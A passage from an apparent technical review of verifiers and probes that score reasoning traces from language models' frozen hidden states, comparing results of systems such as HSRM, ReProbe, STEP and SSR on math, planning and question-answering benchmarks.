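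Changing the threshold for erasing text had a larger effect than moving from layer 31 to layer 27. The head outputs a probability that the text is correct. Erasing only when this probability fell below 0.1 gave 0.714, compared with 0.676 at the usual threshold of 0.5. Only four erasures are allowed, so it is better to save them for clear errors.

Heads with two, four and eight layers predicted errors with 97% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 96% for the linear head, but all three gave slightly fewer good test cases. HSRM's simpler head also did about as well as its default one. In both studies, a small head was enough to extract the task-relevant information in the frozen states.

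### What freezing costs

To measure how much accuracy a verifier loses by keeping its backbone frozen, one has to train the same head twice, once on frozen features and once while also training the backbone or an adapter. None of these layer and input experiments measures that loss.

Oh and colleagues train an adapter together with the head in DiVR, their verifier for diffusion language models. Their main accuracy results are for the two combined, so they don't show how much the adapter adds.

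Their preliminary experiment on Sudoku shows that some information is easy to read without an adapter. A linear probe on the generator's final-layer states separated wrong cells from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the generator's own confidence. However, the researchers had already trained this generator on Sudoku, though not as a verifier. The task was also different, since the probe identified wrong digits in a filled grid, while DiVR predicts whether a partly written solution will succeed.

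The best direct evidence comes from a different task, choosing a retriever for question answering. A retriever is a program that finds relevant passages before a language model writes the answer. *RAGCompass* (Six, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose among five retrievers for each question. A backbone with 600 million parameters reads the question together with each retriever's passages, and a head compares the five outputs. The measure is the F1 overlap between the final and reference answers, on questions where the best two retrievers give noticeably different results.

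Always using the best single retriever gave an F1 of 0.278. Fine-tuning the backbone to score the passages raised this to 0.341, and a small Transformer head trained on the hidden states of that backbone, now frozen, reached 0.355. About twenty other head designs on frozen features levelled off at around 0.35. Training the backbone and head together gave 0.360 to 0.362, and a new head trained on the frozen backbone from one of those runs also reached 0.360. Freezing the backbone after it had learned the task therefore barely reduced F1.

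Even the small gain from joint training may be due to chance. Over three seeds, joint training with the same loss averaged 0.352 ± 0.007, and the frozen version averaged 0.355 ± 0.003.

"Frozen" can be misleading here, because the team had adapted the backbone to the task before freezing it. An earlier experiment by Six and colleagues comes closer to testing an ordinary pretrained backbone. It put the passages from all five retrievers into one prompt and trained a linear head on the hidden state of the last token. With a frozen backbone, F1 was 0.274 ± 0.003, slightly worse than always using the best single retriever. Training the backbone as well raised F1 to 0.286 ± 0.007. These runs came before the fine-tuning described above, so the frozen model was presumably the original one. Both results are poor and the design was weak, but they suggest that freezing hurts performance more when the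 backbone has not yet learned the task.

Adaptation also changed what the hidden states contain. After fine-tuning, the backbone's states for the five retrievers were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the same direction). A linear model that used these states reached an F1 of 0.306, while one that used only the five final scores reached 0.342. Most of the easily readable information had moved into the score. The same could happen in a verifier that puts a new head on a frozen PRM, especially if the head needs information that the PRM's original training didn't reward.

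The result could be different for checking reasoning than for choosing a retriever. When choosing a retriever, the candidates are five sets of passages, and the backbone was designed to judge whether passages are relevant. A language model that has just made an algebra mistake may represent that mistake much less clearly than this backbone represents relevance.

### The missing comparison

If an experiment changes only one part of a verifier, its result may not hold when the other parts are different. HSRM's two-point gain from the pairwise loss was measured with a frozen backbone and whole traces, while PQM's gains were measured with a retrained backbone and step labels. The two systems also differ in many other ways, so comparing their gains can't show whether a ranking loss is more useful when the backbone is frozen.

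The effect of the loss may depend on whether the backbone is frozen. If the pairwise loss helps by keeping a small head from using its capacity on problem difficulty, it should help most with frozen features. A fine-tuned backbone can learn better features for both difficulty and errors, so the loss may matter less. But if the frozen states contain little information about a faulty step, neither loss can make up for that.

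Testing this would take four verifiers built from the same pretrained model: frozen with BCE, frozen with a pairwise loss, retrained with BCE, and retrained with a pairwise loss. All four would learn from the same step labels, and the pairs in the pairwise loss would ideally be alternative next steps after the same prefix. None of the papers in this section includes this comparison.

Six and colleagues come closest with their retriever labels. They compared a pointwise loss with a listwise one, which turns the five scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and therefore depends only on score differences. With a frozen, already adapted backbone, the listwise loss scored 0.5 F1 points higher. When the backbone was also trained, the pointwise loss scored 0.4 points higher. Both differences are within the spread over seeds, though their directions are what one would expect if ranking helps frozen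 backbones more.

A convincing version would need many runs. If accuracy varies by one point between seeds, which is typical of HSRM's results, and each of the four verifiers gets five runs, the estimate of how much more the pairwise loss helps with a frozen backbone than with a retrained one would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. A true difference of one point would then be hard to detect. The retrained verifiers would use most of the compute. Li and Li needed about six hours on eight GPUs for one main training run, so ten such runs would take 480 GPU-hours. The frozen verifiers could share one set of stored hidden states, so it would be practical to train them with dozens of seeds and tune the learning rate separately for each loss.

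## Trials in choosing among sampled solutions and steps

A verifier with a frozen backbone is worth using if it finds errors or picks answers better than methods that need similarly little compute, such as a majority vote. Trials of complete systems can test this, but they rarely show which design choice made the difference, because the systems differ in several ways at once.

### Finding faulty steps in three domains

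Ni and colleagues ran the broadest trial of step scores from a frozen generator. They sampled three traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 10,800 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, labelled every step for one version of ReProbe, and Qwen3-8B labelled its own steps for another. Both labellers could see the reference answer.

The team then tested ReProbe on eight datasets: three in math, three in planning (trips, meetings and calendars) and two in question answering. The table gives the PR-AUC for detecting faulty steps, averaged over the datasets in each domain. The first row shows chance level, which is much higher for planning because about half the steps there are faulty.

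| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning | Question answering | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.533 | 0.121 | 0.278 |
| Best untrained score | 0.174 | 0.572 | 0.187 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.738 | 0.382 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 0.488 | 0.800 | 0.397 | 0.582 |
| ReProbe, the generator's own labels | 0.498 | 0.801 | 0.467 | 0.604 |

The untrained score in the second row, the probability the generator assigned to its own words, is barely better than chance. The PRM, the strongest of the eight tested, is slightly ahead of ReProbe in mathematics overall. It leads on GSM8K and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs, but ReProbe leads on MATH by 0.558 to 0.531. ReProbe is clearly ahead in planning and question answering, although both verifiers were trained only on mathematics.

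DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels, so the results depend on how accurately it judges steps. It agreed with human labels on 95% of 17,067 steps from the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. On about 1,000 other steps that the team labelled by hand, agreement ranged from 87% on ProofNet to 99% on ScienceQA. About 82% of Qwen3-8B's steps on ProofNet count as correct, so a judge that approved every step would score almost as well there as DeepSeek-R1 did. The PRM's lead on ProofNet, 0.310 to 0.264, could easily come from labelling errors.

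ReProbe's training and test labels came from the same prompt, which instructs the judge to look for redundant reasoning as well as errors. The PRMs were trained on labels with other definitions, so some of ReProbe's lead may come from matching the judge's standard rather than from finding more errors. Ni and colleagues also used samples from GSM8K, StrategyQA and ScienceQA to decide which training checkpoint to keep, so the question-answering sets were not completely new to ReProbe. The planning sets were new to it and are therefore a cleaner test of transfer.

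The result also varies with the generator. With Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, ReProbe scored higher than the best PRM (0.447 to 0.427). It scored lower with Phi-4 (0.448 to 0.474) and with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode (0.585 to 0.613). Most of the Qwen3-32B gap comes from GSM8K, where ReProbe scored 0.535 and the PRM 0.930. For the thinking models, the team trained ReProbe on only 10,800 traces and cut each off at 1,024 tokens, so the training data included only the beginning of long traces.

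A PRM and a probe seem to catch partly different errors. When Ni and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the scores of ReProbe and a PRM, PR-AUC on GSM8K rose to 0.674, from 0.613 for the PRM alone and 0.594 for ReProbe alone. They also ran ReProbe first and called the PRM only on steps that looked doubtful, which skipped about 56% of the PRM calls on MATH and kept the PRM's accuracy.

### From step scores to answers

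Better detection of faulty steps led to only slightly better answers in best-of-N. Ni and colleagues sampled ten traces per problem in mathematics and question answering and five in planning, and rated each trace by its step scores. One trace from Qwen3-8B was correct 59.8% of the time, averaged over the eight sets. The best PRMs raised this to 61.5%, and the four versions of ReProbe raised it to between 61.9% and 62.8%. All of them left most of the possible gain unused, since at least one candidate was correct for 75.8% of problems on average. (The paper prints 72.1%, which doesn't match its own results for the separate sets.)

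The best version beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 1.3 points, almost entirely because of trip planning, where it scored 17.2% and the PRM scored 7.2%. On the other seven sets, the two differ by at most 1.5 points.

ReProbe's advantage was larger in beam search. The team kept five prefixes, sampled five next steps from each, and tested on seven of the eight sets. The best version of ReProbe averaged 76.6%, compared with 71.6% and 70.7% for the two strongest PRMs. The biggest differences were in question answering. On StrategyQA, for example, ReProbe reached 96.7%, compared with 86.7% and 79.2% for the PRMs.

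The beam-search results are uneven, however. On MATH, no verifier matched the 92.4% reported for a single ordinary trace. One PRM lowered the GSM8K score from 95.6% to 80.4%. The four versions of ReProbe ranged from 70.0% to 76.6%, a wider range than the gap between ReProbe and the PRMs, and followed no clear pattern. Labels from DeepSeek-R1 gave better results than the generator's own labels when the probe read hidden states, but worse when it read attention weights. Without repeated training runs, nobody can tell how much of this is chance.

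For Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, ReProbe detected faulty steps best but did not stand out at selecting answers. In best-of-10 selection it averaged 60.6% over five sets, while the best PRM averaged 63.0%. Picking the trace with the highest probability under the generator also gave 60.6% and required no training.

### Trained rankings against untrained scores

Scores that need no training are an important baseline. The generator computes the probability of every token it writes, so a program can rank traces by their total log-probability without running the model again. It can also use average entropy, which measures how evenly the generator spread its probability over possible next tokens, or prefer the shortest trace.

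Li and Zhu compared untrained scores with HSRM, which ranks whole traces and is trained with a pairwise loss. They used four sizes of Qwen3 and four benchmarks, including OlympiadBench and AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Each table cell shows HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy, followed by that of the best untrained score, in per cent.

| Data set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
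|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.6 / 83.2 | 92.6 / 92.2 | 95.0 / 94.3 | 95.8 / 95.4 |
| MATH-500 | 77.3 / 76.4 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 87.0 / 86.8 | 87.8 / 87.6 |
| AIME | 9.1 / 7.4 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 17.7 / 19.3 | 21.7 / 21.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6 / 40.0 | 50.1 / 49.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 | 53.1 / 52.5 |

HSRM beats the best untrained score in 12 of the 16 cells, ties in two and loses in two, with a mean gain of 0.6 points. Li and Zhu picked the best untrained score for each cell after seeing the results. Total log-probability was the best in seven cells, and various measures of entropy and length were the best in the rest. A user has to choose a score in advance and would often choose a worse one, so HSRM's practical advantage is larger than 0.6 points. The paper doesn't report results for a single fixed score, so the size of that advantage is unknown. It also leaves out majority voting, which needs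 neither training nor access to the generator's internals.

The AIME results are weak evidence either way, because Li and Zhu had only 20 problems for training and 70 for testing. Each test problem changes the score by 1.4 percentage points.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat HSRM only slightly on GSM8K and by the most on AIME. Li and Zhu attribute its lead on the harder benchmarks to its size and mathematical training. HSRM did at least as well as EORM, a small text verifier trained with the same kind of loss, in 15 of 16 comparisons. It also beat EORM with three Llama generators, by 3.1 to 8.1 points on GSM8K and by 3.6 to 4.5 points on MATH-500.

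The verifier becomes useful with few training problems. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the score was 83.4% after training on 25 problems and 86.2% after training on 500, while within-problem AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.716. Sampling 64 candidate traces per problem instead of 8 helped less, adding at most 1.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500.

Guo and colleagues report larger gains for SWIFT, which also gives one score per trace but uses a pointwise loss. They trained it separately for each of six data sets, using 6,000 questions with eight traces each. They mainly compared it with six ready-made reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned one of these, EurusRM-7B, on the same traces as SWIFT. The table gives accuracy averaged over three generators and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

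| Data set | Best ready-made reward model | EurusRM-7B after fine-tuning | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 85.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 70.2% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 62.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin through several flips) | 72.0% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

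Fine-tuning closed almost all of the gap on GSM8K and CoinFlip, so SWIFT's advantage over the ready-made models on those sets came mostly from training on the task. On code comprehension and MATH, SWIFT stayed 8.0 and 6.4 points ahead of the fine-tuned model. Those gaps are harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues fine-tuned with a very small adapter (rank 4), and this improved EurusRM-7B by only 0.1 points on MATH. A better-tuned run might have come closer. The main tables also omit majority voting and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that beats HSRM on hard problems.

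### Transfer to other data sets

SWIFT's results come from verifiers trained and tested on the same data set. Li and Zhu tested transfer by training HSRM on GSM8K or MATH-500 alone and evaluating it on OlympiadBench. With either training set and at all four sizes of Qwen3, HSRM beat an EORM trained on the same data and scored close to the 7-billion-parameter PRM.

This shows that HSRM didn't just learn habits specific to easy word problems. The transfer is modest, though, because the generator stays the same and both sets contain mathematics. Scoring close to the PRM also means less on OlympiadBench than it would elsewhere, because all the scorers have similar accuracy there. Even total log-probability came within 1.6 points of an HSRM trained on OlympiadBench itself. All of them fall far short of the accuracy a perfect selector would reach with the same eight candidates.

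The choice of training problems affects transfer too. Ni and colleagues trained two versions of ReProbe on 2,000 mathematics questions each, one on a varied set and the other on questions similar to one another. Across all eight test sets, the version trained on varied questions had a PR-AUC of 0.507, compared with 0.461 for the other. Most of the benefit was in planning, which neither version had trained on.

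### Reading a thinking model after it has finished thinking

When a model thinks at length before it answers, HSRM ranks its traces better from the states of the answer section alone. The full results on MATH-500 show that accuracy improved much less than AUROC:

| Generator | States read | Accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | everything | 82.0% ± 0.8 | 0.669 ± 0.027 |
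| Qwen3-1.7B | answer section | 83.7% ± 0.9 | 0.736 ± 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | everything | 86.3% ± 1.7 | 0.672 ± 0.044 |
| Qwen3-4B | answer section | 87.0% ± 0.0 | 0.884 ± 0.023 |

The likely reason, as Li and Zhu suggest, is that a state from the thinking may reflect a mistake that the model later fixes, which misleads a verifier that predicts the outcome. By the time the model writes the answer section, it has settled on a result.

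The averaging in HSRM's head probably makes this worse. If a trace has 60 thinking steps and five answer steps, the five that matter most make up only 8% of the average. A head that learned to weight the steps might do better with the full trace, but Li and Zhu didn't try one on thinking models.

The rise in AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884 is also less certain than its small spread suggests. The accuracies and their standard deviations are exactly what three training runs on 100 test problems would produce. Only problems with both right and wrong traces count towards AUROC, and a generator this accurate produces few such problems. Their scarcity would also explain why accuracy hardly changed.

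A verifier that reads only the answer section does not help save computation, because the generator has produced nearly all its tokens by then. To stop bad traces early, a verifier has to use the states from the thinking.

### Stopping weak traces early

STEP deletes the trace with the lowest average step score so far whenever the GPU runs out of memory. The surviving traces then vote on the answer, weighted by their scores. Liang and colleagues started 64 traces per problem with three generators and compared STEP with a plain majority vote over 64 complete traces. They tested on AIME, HMMT (a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), judging whether two programs are equivalent (EquiBench), and logic puzzles (DivLogicEval). Each cell gives the time saved and the change in accuracy, in points.

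| Generator | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 and 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | EquiBench | DivLogicEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53%, +1.6 | 58%, +6.3 | 12%, +0.4 | 10%, +3.6 | 8%, +1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 61%, +1.7 | 63%, +3.4 | 22%, +1.1 | 8%, +1.7 | 16%, +1.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69%, +0.8 | 74%, +1.2 | 59%, +0.4 | 55%, +1.7 | 28%, +0.3 |

Liang and colleagues report average savings of 45–70%. Savings are that large when traces are long enough to fill the memory, as in competition mathematics. On the three other benchmarks, savings with the two smaller generators were between 8% and 22%.

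STEP saves time mainly by eliminating waits for memory rather than by generating less text. With a majority vote on HMMT 2025, the DeepSeek model spent 1,526 seconds per problem waiting for memory and 1,256 seconds generating. STEP cut the waiting to zero and the generation to 1,024 seconds, so 87% of the time saved was waiting time. Deleting random traces at the same moments would remove the waiting just as well. DeepConf, which stops traces when the generator's confidence drops, produced slightly fewer tokens than STEP on HMMT with this model but took 57% longer.

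The scorer decides which traces to delete and how much weight the others get. To test the weighting alone, Liang and colleagues applied three voting rules to the same 64 complete traces. On HMMT 2025 with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a majority vote reached 65.0%, a vote weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 67.5%, and a vote weighted by STEP's scorer reached 71.7%. The scorer beat the PRM by 0.5 to 4.2 points in all six combinations of generator and benchmark tested. The PRM was trained on much shorter solutions, which may have hurt its performance on long thinking traces.

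Pruning reduces this gain. The full system, which deletes traces as it runs, reached 70.0% on HMMT 2025 with the same generator, 1.7 points below the weighted vote over all the traces. The average loss over the six combinations was about one point. Some of the deleted traces would evidently have helped the vote, but losing them is an acceptable tradeoff on benchmarks where the system runs more than twice as fast.

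STEP's scorer was trained only on HMMT problems from 2012 to 2023, yet it also beat majority voting in science, code and logic. The gains are small, and each AIME or HMMT contest has just 30 problems, each run four times. But accuracy rose in all 15 cells of the results table, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

### A model that rejects its own steps

Pruning can only remove whole traces, but a system could instead discard a single bad step and sample another from the same point. Xiong, Liu and colleagues published a method for this, called Self-Step Rejection (SSR), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (October 2026). It comes closer than STEP, ReProbe or HSRM to combining a frozen backbone, step scores and a ranking loss. The generator's weights stay frozen, but a low-rank adapter, switched on only for scoring, turns the same network into a gate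 that accepts or rejects each new step. A step here is a block of up to 2,048 tokens, so a typical solution has about nine.

To train the gate, the team needed to know which steps do harm. The obvious label is the change in continuation value from one step to the next, but rollouts measure it poorly. On a trace that they examined closely, the average change was about 0.05. Detecting a change that small with 80% power takes roughly

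$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}600$$

rollouts at each end of the step. With 16 rollouts, only 2% to 24% of the changes were distinguishable from noise, depending on the generator.

Xiong and colleagues therefore measure the total drop since the start of the problem. Suppose the generator solves a problem in 80% of attempts. The gate's barrier is 30% lower, at 0.56. If the estimated continuation values after each of four steps are 0.88, 0.63, 0.25 and 0.19, the first step gets the label "accept". The second gets no label because its value is too close to the barrier for 16 rollouts to show which side it is on. The third gets "reject". The fourth gets no label because its low value may be due entirely to the third step. This avoids unreliable labels on steps after the first error, which caused problems for PQM.

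The loss combines binary cross-entropy with a pairwise loss on accepted and rejected steps that follow the same prefix. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the gate to increase the share of correct final answers. At test time the system allows eight attempts at each step and 12 rejections per problem.

The team tested SSR on 293 competition problems from five sets. The table gives accuracy averaged over the sets and, in brackets, the number of generated tokens relative to a single trace.

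| Generator | One trace | SSR | Majority of 8 | Random rejection | External verifier rejects steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% (1.21) | 62.4% (8.11) | 54.5% (1.14) | 56.2% (1.14) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% (1.40) | 30.2% (8.06) | 20.9% (1.26) | 24.8% (1.12) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% (1.28) | 70.6% (7.34) | 60.3% (1.14) | 56.3% (1.11) |

For two of the generators, SSR matched or beat a majority vote over eight traces while using about a sixth as many tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the majority vote scored 3.8 points higher.

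The random-rejection baseline gives a rough idea of the noise. Replacing steps at random shouldn't change accuracy on average, because the replacements come from the same distribution, but accuracy changed by −4.2 and +3.6 points for two of the generators. The noise may be higher for this baseline and the external verifier than for SSR. On two test sets of 100 problems each, these two baselines' scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the team ran them on only 30 problems per set. SSR's gains of 5 to 10 points are larger than this noise and appear in all 15 combinations of generator and test set.

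SSR also provides some of the best evidence for a ranking loss on steps. Removing the pairwise loss lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 64.6% to 58.5%. Part of that drop came from rejecting less often, since token use also fell, from 1.21 to 1.14 times that of a single trace. When the team made the full system reject less often, to bring its token use down to the same 1.14 times, it reached 62.1%, so the pairwise loss added about 3.6 points at equal token use. This gain depends on pairs that share a prefix and on an adapter that can reshape the hidden states, so it may be smaller for a head on unadapted states.

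The paper compares SSR's gate with a small network that Xiong and colleagues trained on the hidden states of the unadapted generator. The gate was better at telling apart candidates that follow the same prefix. But the two differ in their training loss as well as in the adapter, so the comparison doesn't measure how much freezing the generator hurts performance.

Accuracy depended heavily on step size. It was between 64.1% and 64.6% with blocks of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but only 54.7% with blocks of 256 tokens and 54.4% with blocks of 512, no better than a single trace. At 256 tokens, a solution has about 63 steps, so the budget of 12 rejections may run out before the end. At 512 tokens, it has about 32 steps, and the budget should usually last. The harm done by one short step may instead be too small for the gate to detect. In either case, SSR's success with long blocks doesn't carry over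 to verifiers that judge single lines.

SSR also takes much more compute to train than a small head. Training took about 200 hours on a node of H200 GPUs for each generator, mostly to sample rollouts and full solutions, whereas ReProbe's head took about four GPU-hours. On the 293 test problems, SSR ran for 1.26 hours and the majority vote for 8.81 hours. If the training node were about as fast as the six GPUs used for testing, SSR would have to replace a majority vote on nearly 8,000 problems before it saved time overall.

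### Stronger generators and other tasks

All five systems ran on open-weight generators with 1 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current models, but their results give some idea of what happens as generators improve. On GSM8K, HSRM's lead over the best untrained score shrank from 2.4 points with Qwen3-1.7B to 0.4 points with Qwen3-14B. With Phi-4, a single trace was correct on 97.9% of the GSM8K problems that Ni and colleagues used, and a majority vote, ReProbe and four of the PRMs reached 100%. When scores are this high, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a good verifier from a mediocre one. AIME 2025 is approaching the same point, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 81.3% of it with one trace and the strongest current models do better.

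Harder problems leave more room for improvement, but there is not yet evidence that the small heads can provide it. HSRM's gains on AIME average out to zero, and the PRM outperforms HSRM by the widest margin on that benchmark. On the planning sets, where Qwen3-8B fails most of the time, beam search with ReProbe still solved at most 16% of the trip problems.

Nearly all the tasks also have a short answer that a program or a judge can check, and HSRM, SWIFT and STEP get their training labels from these checks. Liang and colleagues note that open-ended work, such as writing code or long documents, would need a way other than voting to combine the traces. ReProbe's labels come from a judge that reads the steps, so it doesn't need checkable final answers. But the judge had a reference solution to compare the steps with, and agreement with human labels was lowest on proofs, where a short final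 answer helps little.

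## Probing studies of whether hidden states reveal the faulty step

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen hidden states to find out what information those states contain. It can have the same architecture as STEP's scoring head. People who build a verifier may not care what its score is based on as long as the score is useful, but researchers train a probe to learn whether the states contain a particular fact, such as which step of a trace went wrong. If the probe succeeds by using a correlated fact instead, they will draw the wrong conclusion.

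Probes on hidden states can often predict whether an answer is correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split long traces from six reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a new line of reasoning, then merged the pieces so that each segment contained an intermediate answer. They trained a linear probe or a two-layer perceptron to predict whether that answer was correct from the last-layer hidden state at the end of the segment. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. Stopping generation once the probe's score was high enough reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

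The probe could partly predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model wrote it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a segment, 69% halfway through and 65% a tenth of the way in. The early figures are hard to interpret because a probe could reach them by learning which problems the model usually solves.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show how such a correlation can mislead in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They trained probes on Qwen3-14B's hidden states to tell apart deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, with 250 questions of each kind. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so a probe that only recognised the benchmark would do just as well. The hidden states also came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had started to reason.

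When the team removed everything in the states that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%). The benchmark and the kind of reasoning always coincided, so removing information about one also removed information about the other. The result therefore doesn't prove that the states contain nothing about the kind of reasoning. Separating the two would require a benchmark that contains all three kinds of reasoning in the same format.

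### Predicting failure and locating it

The main confound for correctness probes is problem difficulty. A probe that gave 0.9 to every step on easy problems and 0.2 to every step on hard ones would predict failures well, but it would give all four lines of the pen trace the same score, so it couldn't identify the bad subtraction.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes this precise by splitting the pooled AUROC into two parts:

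$$A_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda A_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both traces attempt the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem has $A_{\text{within}}=0.5$, because every pair within a problem is a tie. If a study samples one trace per problem, $\lambda=0$ and the pooled AUROC includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem, so problem difficulty alone could explain even a high value.

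Within-problem AUROC compares whole traces, so a high score doesn't show that a probe can locate an error. Finding the faulty step requires comparing steps within one trace, which has to be tested separately.

### Three types of failure

Subhnil and colleagues tested prediction and location on the same traces. They sampled 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, usually four for each of 35,854 hard mathematics problems. About 20% of the 4B traces and 17% of the 8B traces were wrong. The study defined a step as a block of at least 400 tokens.

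The team classified each wrong trace by its continuation values, which they estimated from rollouts. For step $t$, they define the best reachable value as the highest continuation value at that step or any later one:

$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}.$$

This number can only stay the same or fall as the trace goes on. The step at which recovery is lost, here called the fatal step, is the first one where $V_t^*$ is at most 0.1. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. In this invented trace, the fatal step is step 5:

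| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts out of 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated continuation value | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

All eight rollouts from step 2 fail, but the later values show that the trace was still recoverable. If the true chance of success is 10%, eight independent rollouts all fail 43% of the time. A simpler rule that picks the first step with the lowest estimated value would choose step 2. In the team's data, the simpler rule and the team's own rule chose the same step for only 15% of such failures at 4B and 13% at 8B.

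The trace in the table is a single-step failure (a "PIT" in the paper) because it was recoverable until one particular step. If two of the eight rollouts after step 6 had succeeded, it would be a near miss, where the success rate stays above 0.1 at every tested prefix. If the success rate is at or below 0.1 from step 0 onwards, the trace is a capability gap, and the model seems unable to solve the problem.

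The labels are noisy. The main set of rollouts covers about 62% of the steps, with eight rollouts for most prefixes and 16 for some. A second set, for the 4B model, has four or eight rollouts per prefix. Of 815 traces that were single-step failures in the second set, 84 were in a different category in the main set.

A limit of 4,096 tokens per rollout may also distort the categories, because the original traces could run to 16,000 tokens. If a problem needs 8,000 tokens of work, rollouts from the start will run out of tokens and fail. If the trace then contains an error halfway through, later rollouts will fail too, and the trace will count as a capability gap even though another full attempt might succeed. Bulut found a related effect with a smaller model, Ministral-3 3B. When continuations were limited to 1,024 tokens, some traces seemed to have a breakthrough partway through, after which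 continuations suddenly began to succeed. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens made the same problems solvable almost from the start.

### What the probe detects and misses

The team's main probe, the "confidence probe", is a four-layer Transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters. It reads states from layers 23 and 24 at one position per step and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. They trained it with binary cross-entropy, using the final label as the target at every step, and tested it on unseen problems.

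At the final step, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A text baseline reached 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B, using boosted decision trees on eleven features of the trace, such as how often it backtracks and how long its sentences are. The probe's lead of about 0.035 is too large to be chance but smaller than the 0.05 the team had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states. After the team removed the effects of trace length, difficulty, problem source and two features of the answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.73 at 4B and 0.72 at 8B. The hidden states therefore add some information, but simple properties of the text and problem account for much of the result.

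The probe missed some types of failure much more often than others. A miss means the probe gave a wrong trace at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| Single-step failure | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

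The high miss rates depend partly on the cutoff. More than 80% of all traces are correct, so even a somewhat suspicious trace may rightly score above 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong traces but also raise more false alarms. The difference in miss rates between the types is more informative. For the 8B model, single-step failures were still missed 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses after the team controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at the start. For the 4B model, this difference was only 3.7 points.

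One possible explanation is that after a fatal step, the model settles on a wrong answer and develops it consistently, while in a near miss the outcome is still uncertain at the end. But which group scores higher also depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe used the same states but was trained on rollout success rates for wrong traces. It scored single-step failures lower than near misses, the opposite of the confidence probe. The two probes also differed in their attention and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause.

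### A rule based on length

Fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The team therefore compared every probe with a rule that always predicts a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. They chose the fraction using other problems and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal one.

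| Generator | What the probe learned to predict | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | the fatal step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | rollout success at each step | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | the final label | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | rollout success at each step | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The probe in the first row had the best chance of success because it read the whole finished trace and was trained directly on about 9,000 labelled fatal steps. It still did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. The probe trained on final labels took as its prediction the step where its score dropped most. This rule works for the sign error in PQM's example, but on these traces it did much worse than a prediction that ignores the content.

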